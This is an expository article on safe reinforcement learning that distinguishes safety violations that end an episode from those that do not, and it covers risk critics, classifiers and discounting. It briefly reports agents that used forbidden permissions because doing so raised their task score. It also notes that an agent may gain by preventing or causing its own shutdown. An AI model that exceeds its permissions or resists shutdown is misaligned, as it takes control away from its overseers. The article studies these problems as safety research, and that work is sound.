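# Safety violations that do not end the episode in reinforcement learning, and why they are harder to handle than those that do

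## What it means for a violation to end an episode or not

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it a high total reward. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines safe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise expected reward in problems where the system must also perform reasonably well or respect safety constraints during learning, after it, or both.

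A safety violation may end the episode or let it continue. A delivery robot that drives into an open stairwell ends its episode, whereas one that scrapes a wall keeps driving and may scrape another. Researchers have a clean theory for violations that end the episode. Violations that don't are harder to handle because the agent can commit more of them, and because its best next action may depend on the ones it has already committed.

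### The basic model

Most of this work starts from the Markov decision process, or MDP. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual definition. An MDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, a reward function $R$, and a distribution over starting states. For the delivery robot, the state might be its position and whether it still has the parcel. The actions are moves, and $T$ accounts for the effects of things like a slippery floor.

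"Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. If the designer defines the state as position and parcel, the state omits past scrapes, so a robot that chooses its moves from the state alone cannot take them into account.

A policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. In the environments that Leike and colleagues built, everything resets at the start of each episode. An episode ends when the agent reaches its goal or has taken 100 steps, and in some environments it also ends when something goes badly wrong. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal.

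Some tasks have no step limit, so the sum of rewards can grow without bound. The usual remedy is a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which gives a reward $t$ steps away the weight $\gamma^t$ and makes the return $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. One can read $\gamma$ as impatience or, more usefully here, as the probability that the run continues after each step. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this second reading by letting the run stop at a random time $T_\gamma$, independent of the agent's actions, with $\Pr(T_\gamma = t) = (1-\gamma)\gamma^t$. The chance that the run is still going at step $t$ is then $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent plans as if each step had a 1% chance of being its last, however safely it acts.

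The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is the reward expected now plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s')\Big]$$

Suppose the robot needs two moves, one from the loading dock to a landing beside the stairwell and one from the landing to the office. Each move gives a reward of -1, delivery gives 50, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. On the second move the robot has a 2% chance of falling. The office and the foot of the stairs are both absorbing states, the standard way to model an ended episode. The process never leaves them and all later rewards are 0, so their value is 0. The landing is therefore worth $-1 + 0.98 \times 50 = 48$, and the dock is worth $-1 + 0.9 \times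 48 = 42.2$.

Adding a 10% chance that the robot scrapes the doorframe on its first move but still reaches the landing leaves the dock's value at 42.2. The fall lowers that value even without a penalty, because it keeps the robot from earning the 50 points, but the scrape has no effect until a designer adds a penalty for it.

But that built-in deterrent works only while the robot expects positive future reward. If a lost robot has no office in reach and is penalized 1 point per step, it does better by falling down the stairs. Leike and colleagues similarly observe that if being off means a return of 0, an agent can gain by preventing shutdown or by causing it, depending on the return it expects from staying on.

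The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives several reasons why safety is more than another term in the reward. A violation may be rare but catastrophic, it may be unacceptable even during training, and there may be no smooth numerical penalty that represents it. Researchers therefore often track violations with a signal separate from the reward.

### Halting and non-halting risk

A violation is a step at which the agent is in a forbidden state or takes a forbidden action. The indicator $v_t$ is 1 at such a step and 0 at any other, so the violation count is $N = \sum_t v_t$. Whoever sets the task decides what is forbidden. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which uses simulated tasks from the Safety Gymnasium suite, lists touching hazards, displacing them, leaving safe regions and exceeding speed limits as violations.

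When violations are counted by step, $N$ can measure how long an unsafe condition lasts more than how many mistakes the robot makes. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026), on household robots, describes unsafe conditions that persist while the robot works, such as a tap left running or a stove left on. If the rule forbids a running tap, forty steps of running water count as forty violations, though most people would call this a single lapse. The robot doesn't have to turn the tap off immediately, since that could disrupt what it is doing, but it must do so before the task ends.

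A halting risk is the risk of a violation that ends the episode. In symbols, with $\bot$ for an absorbing state,

$$v_t = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; s_{t+1} = \bot,$$

from which it follows that $N \le 1$. A non-halting risk is the risk of a violation after which the episode continues, so that the agent still has actions to choose and more violations can follow.

A violation that can happen only once in an episode does not necessarily end it. A robot can break a particular vase only once, but it can keep driving afterwards, so the violation is non-halting. A violation is halting only if it causes the episode to end. If the robot scrapes a wall on step 100 of a 100-step run, the time limit ends the episode, so the scrape is still non-halting. One task can contain both kinds of violation, as when the robot in the example scrapes the doorframe and then ends the episode by falling.

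Writers usually speak of terminal states, absorbing states, early termination, or error states. The terms "halting" and "non-halting" do not seem to have an established use in the literature. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, define error states as undesirable terminal states where the agent's control ends with damage or injury. The closest wording to "halting" is in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a thesis that assumes the interaction between agent and environment "never halts" and then discusses what would change if it could.

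The more familiar distinction between "hard" and "soft" constraints is separate from whether a violation ends the episode. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez et al., 2026) uses "soft" for safety that the agent maintains on average and "hard" for constraints that it must never break. These terms describe how much violation the designer will tolerate. For example, a designer can forbid wall scrapes absolutely, but the episode can continue after one because the robot can still drive.

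### Severity, irreversibility and losing the goal

Some violations that end the episode are serious, but ending the episode is a different property from being serious, being irreversible, or making the task impossible. A few events from the robot's work show how a violation can have some of these four properties without the others.

| Event | Ends the episode | Reversible | Goal still in reach | Severe |
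|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot falls down the stairwell | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Robot scrapes a wall | No | Yes, with paint | Yes | No |
| Robot drops the parcel down the stairwell | No | Not by the robot | No | Mildly |
| Robot injures someone and drives on | No | No | Yes | Very |
| Simulated robot touches a cone, simulator resets | Yes | Yes | Not in that run | No |

The injury is by some way the worst event in the table, and it is non-halting.

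Two of the gridworlds isolate the other distinctions. In one, the agent can reach its goal quickly by pushing a box into a corner, from which nobody can retrieve it. The environment's hidden safety score deducts 10 points for this (5 if the box ends up against a wall), but the agent walks on and collects its reward: irreversible, goal intact, episode still running. In another, a corridor contains a tile that interrupts the agent half the time. An interrupted agent must stay in its cell until the episode runs out, losing a point per step. It has lost its goal, yet the episode has not ended. (The interruption is an intended shutdown and no violation, so the example concerns only the link between losing the goal and ending the run.)

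The best available survey of how researchers model these risks, *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023), uses categories that closely but not exactly match the distinction between violations that end the episode and those that do not. It identifies 178 risk factors, the elements of each problem that create danger, across 72 papers. It classes 57 as reversible, 74 as irreversible and 47 as blocking. The agent can continue after an irreversible event. After a blocking event it can no longer reach any goal state, and this category includes events that restart the run. The survey treats severity as a separate attribute.

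A violation that ends the episode before the agent reaches the goal is blocking, since the agent can no longer act. But a blocking violation need not end the episode. The parcel at the bottom of the stairwell blocks the delivery, while the robot can still roll around the building and hit people. The mapping has 32 death states and 47 blocking factors, so at least 15 of the blocking factors are not death states. Most of the factors labeled "adversary" are also blocking, and an opponent can put the goal out of reach without ending the episode.

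If halting violations are roughly a subset of the blocking ones, then at most 47 of the 178 factors, about 26%, are halting. This bound is rough because "no goal state can be reached" is hard to apply to tasks such as balancing a pole, which have no goal state. The mapping also counts factors that appear in papers, which is weak evidence of how often each kind of accident happens. Still, the count suggests that halting violations, which have the tidier theory, are a minority of those that researchers write about.

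### Cases near the border

A harmless error is still a halting violation if the simulator resets after it. García and Fernández tested their method on four problems in which the errors to avoid were car crashes, helicopter crashes, company bankruptcies and a pole losing its balance. A fallen pole is less serious than a crashed helicopter, and a person could stand it up again in seconds. The fall still meets the definition above, because the decision process ends there, and the agent's control ends with it.

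A single medical treatment can involve both kinds of violation. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that "failure" in intensive care may mean that the patient dies or reaches a critical condition, and it cites work that models death as an absorbing state. Death ends the episode, but a patient in critical condition still needs treatment and can recover and relapse. For all such cases, the survey assigns a cost of 1 when an action leads to failure, and it equates the expected total cost with the probability of failure. This assumes that failure ends the episode, though the survey does not say so. That holds for death, but a patient who becomes critical, recovers and becomes critical again adds 2 to the total, so the expected total can exceed the probability of failure.

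Data leaks are a clearer and more current example of a violation that does not end the episode. Suppose a software agent pastes a customer's records into an outside service while preparing a report, and then delivers an excellent report. The leak is irreversible and possibly severe, but the agent reached its goal and the episode ran to its normal end. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) uses a rule that fits this case. Once a run contains a prohibited step, it stays classed as unsafe, even if someone later repairs the environment. The label applies to the record of the run and does not put the agent in an absorbing state, so the agent can still leak a second customer's data. The paper also points out that several individually permitted actions can add up to an unacceptable state, so the violating step may look innocent by itself.

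Violations of this sort can even help with the task. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) tested agents on work with a software interface where some permissions were off limits, with 48 attempts per condition. The base model committed violations in 27.1% of restricted attempts and scored 0.675 on useful work. After training on the task alone, the violation rate was 75.0% and the work score 0.908, and in 70.8% of attempts the violation was certifiably profitable. Training for safety as well reduced the violation rate to 8.3%, with a work score of 0.689. The safety-trained agent still used the wider permissions in 93.8% of the attempts where it had authorisation, so it had not simply become overcautious. The profit from violations depends on the run continuing, and agents would presumably have gained far less if the first violation had ended the attempt and forfeited the work.

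A damaged robot that can still move is the hardest of these cases to classify. If a scrape bends a wheel, the violation is non-halting because the episode continues, but the robot's actions now have different outcome probabilities. Similarly, in one of the gridworlds, the agent can earn 5 points by drinking a flask of whisky. The episode continues, but the probability that the agent acts randomly rises to 0.9, so it takes far longer to reach the gold. Leike and colleagues note that Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates how well the best policy would do, misjudges this situation because a drunk agent cannot carry out the best policy. They give the agent a signal that shows whether it has drunk the whisky. The robot's state likewise needs to include whether the wheel is bent. Otherwise, the robot's next position does not depend on state and action alone, and the Markov property fails.

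The same type of violation can end some episodes and not others. For example, one wall scrape in twenty might break the axle and end the episode, while the other nineteen only scratch the paint. The definition allows this because it classifies individual events rather than categories such as "scraping a wall".

A robot that breaks an axle falling down the stairs may be repaired and switched back on. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes suspension, after which the agent resumes with a gap in its experience, from death, after which it never runs again. An agent with a single unending life can learn about suspension from its own past but not about death, which it has never experienced. Resets avoid this problem in ordinary training, because the learning algorithm keeps the data from every fall, even after the robot has "died" a thousand times.

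### Facts about the world and choices by the designer

Sometimes what physically happens to the agent determines when an episode ends. In another of the gridworlds, a robot has to cross an island, and water would break it, so the episode ends if it enters the water. A designer could choose a different rule for ending the episode, but it would model the robot less accurately.

Even when a violation ends the episode, only the agent's part is over. An absorbing state has no further costs, but a robot lying at the foot of a stairwell may be blocking a fire exit. Whether a violation ends the episode also depends on how the designer defines an episode. A patient's death is a halting violation for a program that treats only that patient, but a non-halting one for a program that allocates beds across a hospital, because that program goes on making decisions about the other patients.

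In many environments, whether a violation ends the episode depends only on how someone wrote the code. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that act on what they see, offers the same tasks in two settings. In the soft setting, the agent has a budget of violations and plays on within it. In the hard setting, the budget is zero, and a violation can end the episode at once, with all rewards withheld and a large cost added. Any contact with lava is then fatal. The choice of setting has a large effect on how much reward an agent can collect. In the hard version of a task with dangerous drops, agents trained with PPO, a standard reward-maximising algorithm, collected only a small reward for their first leap because the fall damage ended the episode. However, some violations in the hard setting do not end the episode. In a task about carrying weapons, an overloaded agent slows down in the soft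 setting, while in the hard setting it suffers the heavier setback of dropping everything and having to start collecting again, but the episode continues.

Researchers have both added and removed the rule that a violation ends the episode. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022) defines a trajectory as ending as soon as the agent reaches an unsafe state. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for autonomous driving, adapts Recovery RL, an existing method that hands control to a backup policy when the estimated risk is too high. It removes the method's early-stopping condition but keeps its risk formula. The simulated car could therefore keep driving after a violation, but the risk estimate still ignored any violations after the first.

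*EigenSafe* (2025) explicitly treats the first violation as a permanent failure. Once the system leaves a set of allowed states, it counts as unsafe from then on, whatever it does, so the model can merge all the forbidden states into one termination state $K$. Safety is then the probability of not having reached $K$, which can never rise over time. This loses very little information when the violation is a robot falling over, but when it is a wall scrape, a robot that touches one wall and then drives perfectly gets the same record as one that repeatedly hits walls.

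## When a violation ends the episode, risk is an ordinary value function

If the first violation ends the episode, the violation count $N$ is either 0 or 1. Its mean is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[N] = 0 \cdot P(N=0) + 1 \cdot P(N=1) = P(N \ge 1),$$

so the expected violation count and the any-violation probability are the same number. This is convenient because value functions are expected sums, and reinforcement learning has many algorithms for estimating them. A designer who sets a cost of 1 for the violation and 0 for everything else can estimate risk with the same algorithms that estimate reward.

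In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) define the risk of a policy as the probability that it leads the agent into an error state, where the episode ends. They prove that this probability equals the expected total cost without discounting. Geibel (2001) had set up the same problem with "fatal" states in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*.

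Write $\rho^\pi(s)$ for the risk of an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. In an error state $\rho^\pi$ is 1, and in a state where the episode ends safely it is 0. Everywhere else it satisfies

$$\rho^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \rho^\pi(s').$$

This is the Bellman equation with a cost in place of the reward and $\gamma = 1$. No cost term appears in the formula because Geibel and Wysotzki apply the cost when the agent leaves the error state for the absorbing state, not when it enters the error state. The error state itself therefore has a risk of 1. Without discounting, this timing does not affect the risk of earlier states.

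Suppose the delivery robot has to pass three open stairwells and has a 2% chance of falling at each. That 2% is the hazard, the probability of a violation at the next step given that none has occurred so far. We can calculate the risk by working backwards from the last stairwell. Just before the third stairwell, the risk is 0.02. Before the second it is $0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.02 = 0.0396$, and before the first it is $0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.0396 = 0.0588$.

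One can also work forwards. The robot falls at the first stairwell with probability 0.02, at the second with probability $0.98 \times 0.02 = 0.0196$, and at the third with probability $0.98^2 \times 0.02 = 0.0192$. These add up to 0.0588, which is also $1 - 0.98^3$. Adding three chances of 2% gives 0.06. The extra 0.0012 would come from runs with more than one fall, which cannot happen because the first fall ends the episode.

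Calculating the risk does not require a record of past violations, because a robot that has reached the second stairwell cannot have fallen at the first. If the episode continued after a fall, the robot's position would no longer show whether it had already fallen.

### Trading risk against reward

The safest policy is seldom the most useful one, since the robot can avoid every stairwell by staying at the loading dock. Geibel and Wysotzki look for a policy that earns a good return while its risk stays below a threshold that the user sets. They weigh the two against each other in a single function:

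$$V_\xi^\pi(s) = \xi V^\pi(s) - \rho^\pi(s), \qquad \xi \ge 0.$$

With $\xi = 0$, the best policy is the one with the least risk. If that policy exceeds the threshold from some starting state, no policy can meet the threshold there. Larger values of $\xi$ give more weight to reward, and a heuristic procedure adjusts $\xi$ to search for a high-reward policy that meets the threshold.

If the return and the risk use the same discount factor, the weighted function is the value function of a single MDP, whose reward at each step is $\xi$ times the usual reward, minus 1 if an error occurs. Geibel's 2001 version discounts the return but not the risk, so the balance between them shifts as the run goes on, and the guarantees for ordinary value functions no longer apply.

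The weighting can also miss good policies. Suppose the robot has a safe route worth 20 points with no risk, a middle route worth 28 with a risk of 0.05, and a fast route worth 40 with a risk of 0.10, and the threshold is 0.06. The middle route beats the safe one only if $\xi$ is above $0.05/8 = 0.00625$, and the fast one only if $\xi$ is below $0.05/12 = 0.0042$. No value of $\xi$ selects the middle route, so the robot takes the safe one even though the threshold permits the middle one. A robot that took the fast route 60% of the time and the safe route otherwise would average 32 points at the threshold risk of 0.06, but the algorithm searches for deterministic policies.

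Geibel and Wysotzki applied their algorithm to a feed tank with random inflows, upstream of a distillation column. They report that it worked even when they relaxed some of the assumptions behind an earlier solution to the same problem. Their simulation ends a run at the first violation only because they modelled it that way, since a real tank keeps filling and draining after a violation.

### What discounting does to the estimate

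With a discount factor below 1, the expected cost is smaller than the risk. For the three stairwells and $\gamma = 0.9$ it is

$$0.02 + 0.9 \times 0.0196 + 0.81 \times 0.0192 = 0.0532.$$

Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) interpret such a number in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*. For agents that must adapt to a new task with little experience, they define safety as the probability of never reaching an unsafe state. They prove that the discounted version is the probability of staying safe until the run ends, where discounting is again read as a random end to the run.

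So 0.0532 is the probability that the robot falls before somebody calls it away, if it always makes its first move and then has a 10% chance of being called away before each later one. In Li and colleagues' version, the robot can also be called away before its first move, which multiplies the result by another 0.9 and gives 0.0479. Geibel and Wysotzki assign the cost when the agent leaves the error state, which has the same effect.

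Nobody will actually call the robot away, so both numbers are too low. Geibel and Wysotzki warn about this underestimate and interpret $1-\gamma$ as a probability of exit. A designer who allows a risk of at most 0.055 would accept a robot whose true risk is 0.0588, because the discounted estimate is 0.0532.

Discounting can also rank a more dangerous policy as safer. Suppose one policy has a 2% chance of falling on the first move and another has a 3% chance of falling on the tenth. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the second policy's risk is discounted to $0.03 \times 0.9^9 = 0.0116$, which is below the first policy's 0.02. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 fixes this case, but the ranking is wrong again if the 3% risk comes more than about forty steps after the 2% risk.

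Researchers accept these errors because discounting makes the equation easier to solve. An update is a contraction if applying it to any two guesses about the value function multiplies the largest gap between them by at most some fixed factor below 1. Repeating such an update converges to the same answer from any starting guess. Li and colleagues prove that their discounted update is a contraction with factor $\gamma$, and note that the undiscounted one generally isn't.

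Without discounting, the equation for risk can have more than one solution. If a robot can stay safely in a charging bay forever, the equation for the bay's risk $\rho$ is $\rho = \rho$. The true risk is 0, but 0.7 also satisfies the equation, and an algorithm that starts at 0.7 will stay there. With a discount factor of 0.9, the equation becomes $\rho = 0.9\rho$, which only 0 satisfies.

The three stairwells don't have this problem, because every run ends within three moves and three backward passes give the exact risk. Starting every estimate at 0 also avoids the problem if the transition probabilities are known and the policy is fixed. After $k$ passes, each estimate is the probability of a fall within $k$ steps, which rises towards the true risk as $k$ grows. A neural network trained on samples isn't guaranteed to converge this way, so people often use a discount factor close to 1 as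 a compromise.

### Safety critics

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates the risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$. During training, the agent takes an action and observes the next state. If the step led to a violation that ended the episode, the training target is 1. If the episode ended safely, the target is 0. Otherwise, it is $\gamma$ times the critic's estimate for the next state and action. The algorithm moves the old estimate a little towards the target and repeats this over many steps, so information about a violation gradually spreads back to the states before it.

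Setting a violation's target to exactly 1, with nothing added for the future, is correct only because nothing follows the violation. Recovery RL hands control to a backup policy when estimated risk is too high, and its original version fits this case because it ends the episode at a violation. A simpler design rejects any action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold and picks another.

Both designs are circular, since the critic estimates the risk of a policy while its estimates change that policy. A ledge may be dangerous for a robot that wanders but safe for one that a backup policy will pull away from the edge. In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) resolve this circularity by assuming that, after the action being assessed, the agent will take whichever actions it believes are least risky. The agent observes which nearby states are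 unsafe and estimates transition probabilities from how often it has seen each transition. It sets the risk of unsafe states to 1 and works backwards from them over a limited number of steps. The calculation stops at the first unsafe state, so it treats every violation as the end of the episode, even if the episode actually continues.

### Predicting risk with a classifier

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* ends each trajectory at the first unsafe state and uses a classifier instead of a critic to predict risk. An ordinary classifier would need examples of both safe and unsafe actions, and safe ones are hard to identify. An action that preceded a crash can be labeled unsafe, but an action that went well this time might still lead to a crash next time.

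*Contrastive Risk Prediction* avoids the problem by comparing state-action pairs from trajectories that ended badly with pairs from all trajectories. With $y=1$ meaning that the trajectory leads to an unsafe state, the classifier learns

$$F(s,a) = \frac{p(s,a \mid y=1)\,p(y=1)}{p(s,a \mid y=1)\,p(y=1) + p(s,a)}.$$

By Bayes' theorem, $F/(1-F)$ is then the probability that the pair leads to an unsafe state. An output of 0.2 means a risk of 0.25, and an output of 0.5 means a risk of 1, so the method caps the output at 0.5.

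The predictions have two uses. Training stops a trajectory when the predicted risk exceeds a threshold $\eta$, before any violation occurs, and the reward at each step loses $\lambda$ times the predicted risk. To work out how far a trajectory gets before it crosses the threshold, the paper assumes that the risk rises linearly along any trajectory that ends in an unsafe state. If the trajectory has $H$ steps and its risk starts at $p_0$, it crosses the threshold after about

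$$T = \left\lfloor \frac{\eta - p_0}{1 - p_0}\, H \right\rfloor$$

steps. With $H = 100$, $p_0 = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.5$, that is step 44.

A linear rise is plausible for a robot that slowly loses its balance, but it is wrong for the stairwells. A robot that falls at the third stairwell has a risk of 0.0588 before its first move, 0.0396 before its second and 0.02 before its third. Its risk goes down until it falls, and no threshold above 0.06 would have stopped it.

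The assumption also affects how large the penalty has to be. The paper derives a lower bound on $\lambda$ above which every unsafe trajectory scores worse than every safe one of the same length. With the numbers above, rewards between 0 and 1, and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is about 4.6. If the risk instead crosses 0.5 only at the last step, the same derivation gives about 343. A penalty of 5 might still work in that case, but the bound would no longer guarantee it.

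Penalising predicted risk at every step also means that the total penalty no longer measures risk. For the stairwells, the expected sum of the three predictions is 0.117 before discounting, about twice the true risk, because the sum counts a fall at the third stairwell three times and a fall at the first only once.

Despite these weaknesses, the method did well in four simulated robot tasks. The paper reports results comparable to those of a leading method that learns a model of its environment, and much better than those of other methods that learn without one.

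Risk can also be made to rise more steeply as failure approaches. *Modeling Survival in model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moazami and Doerschuk, 2020) trains an agent to balance a pole on a cart, where failure ends the episode. A state $k$ steps before failure gets a danger label of $\gamma^k$ if it falls within a short window, and earlier states get 0. The agent predicts the next state for each action and picks the action with the least dangerous result. The agent learned the task in fewer steps than standard algorithms such as PPO, though this is a single, simple benchmark. The labels are not probabilities, because with $\gamma = 0.9$ the state just before a fall gets 0.9 even if 98 out of 100 robots pass through it unharmed.

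### Exploring close to known states

All the learned risk estimates above need failures as training data. García and Fernández try to avoid this by having the agent estimate how familiar a state is instead of how dangerous it is. Their algorithm, PI-SRL, needs a baseline policy that is safe but mediocre, such as a simple hand-written controller.

In the first stage, the agent builds a memory of states and the actions the baseline took in them. A state is known if it is within a set distance of a stored one. The agent repeats the stored action in known states. In unknown states, the baseline acts and the agent stores that action. In a car-parking task, the agent relied almost entirely on its memory after 40 to 50 trials.

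In the second stage the agent adds random noise to its stored actions to look for better ones, which takes it slightly beyond the known region. If it reaches an unknown state, the baseline takes over until the agent is back in a known one. The agent learns only from episodes whose total reward is close to the best so far, and it replaces a stored action only if the new one turned out better than expected. The designer chooses how much risk to accept by setting the size of the noise, $\sigma$.

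In the parking task, where a collision ends the trial, García and Fernández got the highest reward with $\sigma = 0.09$, but the car collided an average of 78.8 times over 500 trials. With $\sigma = 0.0009$, the car never crashed, but its performance improved only slightly on the baseline. In helicopter hovering, the high-risk setting earned almost as much reward as a method that had won a competition on the same task, with far fewer crashes.

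The memory protects the agent only under conditions like those in which it was built. When García and Fernández tripled the noise in the car's steering and turned off exploration by setting $\sigma$ to 0, the car kept hitting the wall. Mitta and colleagues also object that nearby states may not be equally safe. A robot a centimetre from the top stair and a robot whose wheel is over the edge are close together by most measures of distance.

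The distance test would work just as well if the car could keep driving after a collision. But the evidence for PI-SRL comes from four tasks in which failure ends the episode, so it provides little information about how the algorithm would perform after a collision.

### What stays hard

Even with an exact equation, an agent can't learn about failures it rarely sees. García and Fernández tested Geibel and Wysotzki's method, adapted to continuous actions, on the same four problems. When it gave all or nearly all the weight to risk, it took about 6,000 episodes to learn the risk function for pole balancing and about 3,000 for the helicopter. In a business simulator, where failure means bankruptcy, failures were too rare for it to learn the risk function at all.

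The shortage gets worse as the agent improves. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy's risk is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure, all run with the same policy. Stopping trajectories early when predicted risk is high removes still more evidence, because no one can observe whether the robot would have been fine.

Critics can underestimate risk even without discounting, because an agent that picks the action with the lowest estimated risk tends to pick one whose estimate is too low. Suppose two actions both have a true risk of 0.05, and each estimate is independently 0.02 too high or 0.02 too low with equal probability. The lower estimate is 0.03 three times out of four and 0.07 otherwise, so it averages 0.04. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate is almost always 0.03.

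One remedy is to make the critic conservative by raising its risk estimates for actions that the data doesn't cover well. Mitta and colleagues instead calculate how uncertain the agent should be about each action's risk. Suppose the agent's counts, including its prior assumptions, are 1 fall in 50 tries for one action and 100 falls in 5,000 for another. Both have an expected risk of 2%. Cantelli's inequality, which bounds how far a quantity is likely to exceed its mean, gives 90% confidence that the risk is below 7.9% for the first action and below 2.6% for the second. A cautious agent should prefer the second. However, it may also keep avoiding safe actions because it has seldom tried them.

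None of these methods teaches the agent what to do after a failure. Training data from halting violations contain no later steps, and the risk equation does not use any. If a robot trained this way falls after deployment and lies on a landing with its motors still running, its policy will keep outputting actions, but it has not been trained for that situation.

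## Why the probability of future violations is harder when the episode goes on

The delivery robot can fall down the stairs only once per episode, so its expected number of falls equals its probability of falling. This isn't true of wall scrapes, because the robot drives on after a scrape and may scrape another wall.

Future scrapes can seem harder to predict than future falls, because several measures of safety that agree when a violation ends the episode can differ when the episode continues. The designer then has to choose between them. An obvious choice is the any-violation probability, $P(N \ge 1)$, the probability of at least one violation from now on. But value functions are expected sums, and this probability isn't an expected sum of the usual costs, so a standard critic will estimate the wrong quantity.

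All of that is correct, but a small change to the calculation fixes the estimate. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what the agent should do after it commits a violation, and in estimating risk when it can't tell whether it has committed one.

### Measures that come apart

Suppose a rule forbids contact with walls, and compare two policies over a run of 1,000 steps. Under the wedging policy, the robot has a 1% chance of getting stuck against a wall for 50 steps, and otherwise it touches nothing. Under the brushing policy, it has an independent 0.0005 chance of brushing a wall at every step. Both policies have an expected violation count of 0.5, since $0.01 \times 50 = 0.5$ and $1000 \times 0.0005 = 0.5$. But the any-violation probability is 0.01 for the wedging policy, and for the brushing policy it is

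$$1 - (1 - 0.0005)^{1000} \approx 0.39.$$

The difference comes from how many violating steps there are in the runs that go wrong:

$$\mathbb{E}[N] = P(N \ge 1)\cdot \mathbb{E}[N \mid N \ge 1].$$

A run with a violation has 50 violating steps under the wedging policy and an average of 1.27 under the brushing policy. If the first contact ended the episode, such a run would have exactly one violating step under either policy, and the expected number of violating steps per run would again equal the probability of a violation.

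| Measure | Wedging policy | Brushing policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of any violation | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Expected number of steps in violation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected number of separate incidents | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Expected number of steps in violation if the first one ended the episode | 0.01 | 0.39 |

Which policy is safer depends on why the rule exists. If contact wears down the robot's motor, the time spent in violation matters and the two policies are about equally bad. If somebody has to repaint the wall after every incident, the wedging policy is far better.

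None of these measures accounts for how bad each contact is. If leaning on a wall does 1 unit of damage per step and each brush does 10, the expected damage is 0.5 for the wedging policy and 5 for the brushing policy. An average can also hide a rare disaster. To address this, *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) describes applying Value-at-Risk and conditional Value-at-Risk to the robot's distance from the safe region. At the 95% level, Value-at-Risk is the distance that the robot exceeds in only 5% of cases, and conditional Value-at-Risk is the average distance in those cases. Both let a designer control how far the robot can go into an obstacle.

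Violations that end the episode can also differ in severity. For example, falling down twenty stairs is worse than falling down one. So even for these violations, the probability of a violation, the expected number of violations and the expected total severity are equal only if every violation has a severity of 1 and the designer doesn't discount later violations.

A designer could try to avoid choosing a measure by using the expected count as an upper bound on the probability. By Markov's inequality, $P(N \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[N]$, so a limit of 0.02 on the expected count keeps the any-violation probability below 2%. But the limit may also rule out acceptable policies. The wedging policy has an any-violation probability of 1%, but its expected count is 25 times the limit. Khonji (2023), in *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs*, warns that policies found this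 way respect the safety threshold but can earn arbitrarily less than the best policy that does.

### A product instead of a sum

The expected number of violations, $N = \sum_t v_t$, is easy to calculate because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, even when the steps depend on one another. We can therefore calculate the probability of a violation at each step separately and add the results.

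The product $\prod_t (1 - v_t)$ equals 1 if every step is clean and 0 otherwise, so its expectation is the probability of a run without violations. Multiplying the separate chances of a clean step gives this probability if the steps are independent, but usually not if they aren't. Under the wedging policy, the chance of a violation averages 0.0005 per step, the same as under the brushing policy. Treating the steps as independent would put the wedging policy's probability of at least one violation at about 0.39, when the true figure is 0.01.

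There is still a way to calculate the probability one step at a time, since a product splits into its first factor and the rest. Fix a policy and let $v(s)$ be 1 if state $s$ is forbidden and 0 otherwise. Let $Q(s)$ be the probability of no violation from $s$ onwards, counting $s$ itself. For the run to be clean, $s$ has to be permitted and everything after it has to be clean, so

$$Q(s) = (1 - v(s))\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s')],$$

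where $s'$ is the next state. This step relies on the Markov property. The any-violation probability is $P(s) = 1 - Q(s)$, and substituting gives

$$P(s) = 1 - (1 - v(s))(1 - \mathbb{E}[P(s')]) = v(s) + (1 - v(s))\,\mathbb{E}[P(s')].$$

In a forbidden state, $P(s)$ is 1. In a permitted state, it is the average risk of the states that might come next. If the rule forbids actions as well as states, $v$ also depends on the action, and the derivation is the same.

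The expected violation count, which we can write $C(s)$, has a simpler equation:

$$C(s) = v(s) + \mathbb{E}[C(s')].$$

An ordinary cost critic learns the expected cost, which is calculated without the factor $(1 - v(s))$ used for the probability of failure. The difference is small on paper. Khonji's planning algorithm can enforce a limit on either quantity, and switching its risk calculation from the probability of failure to the expected cost means replacing a single line to remove the factor.

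Omitting the factor is harmless if violations end the episode. After a violation the process is in an absorbing state with no further cost, so $\mathbb{E}[C(s')]$ is already 0 and multiplying it by 0 changes nothing. But if the robot drives on after a violation, the critic also adds any later violations.

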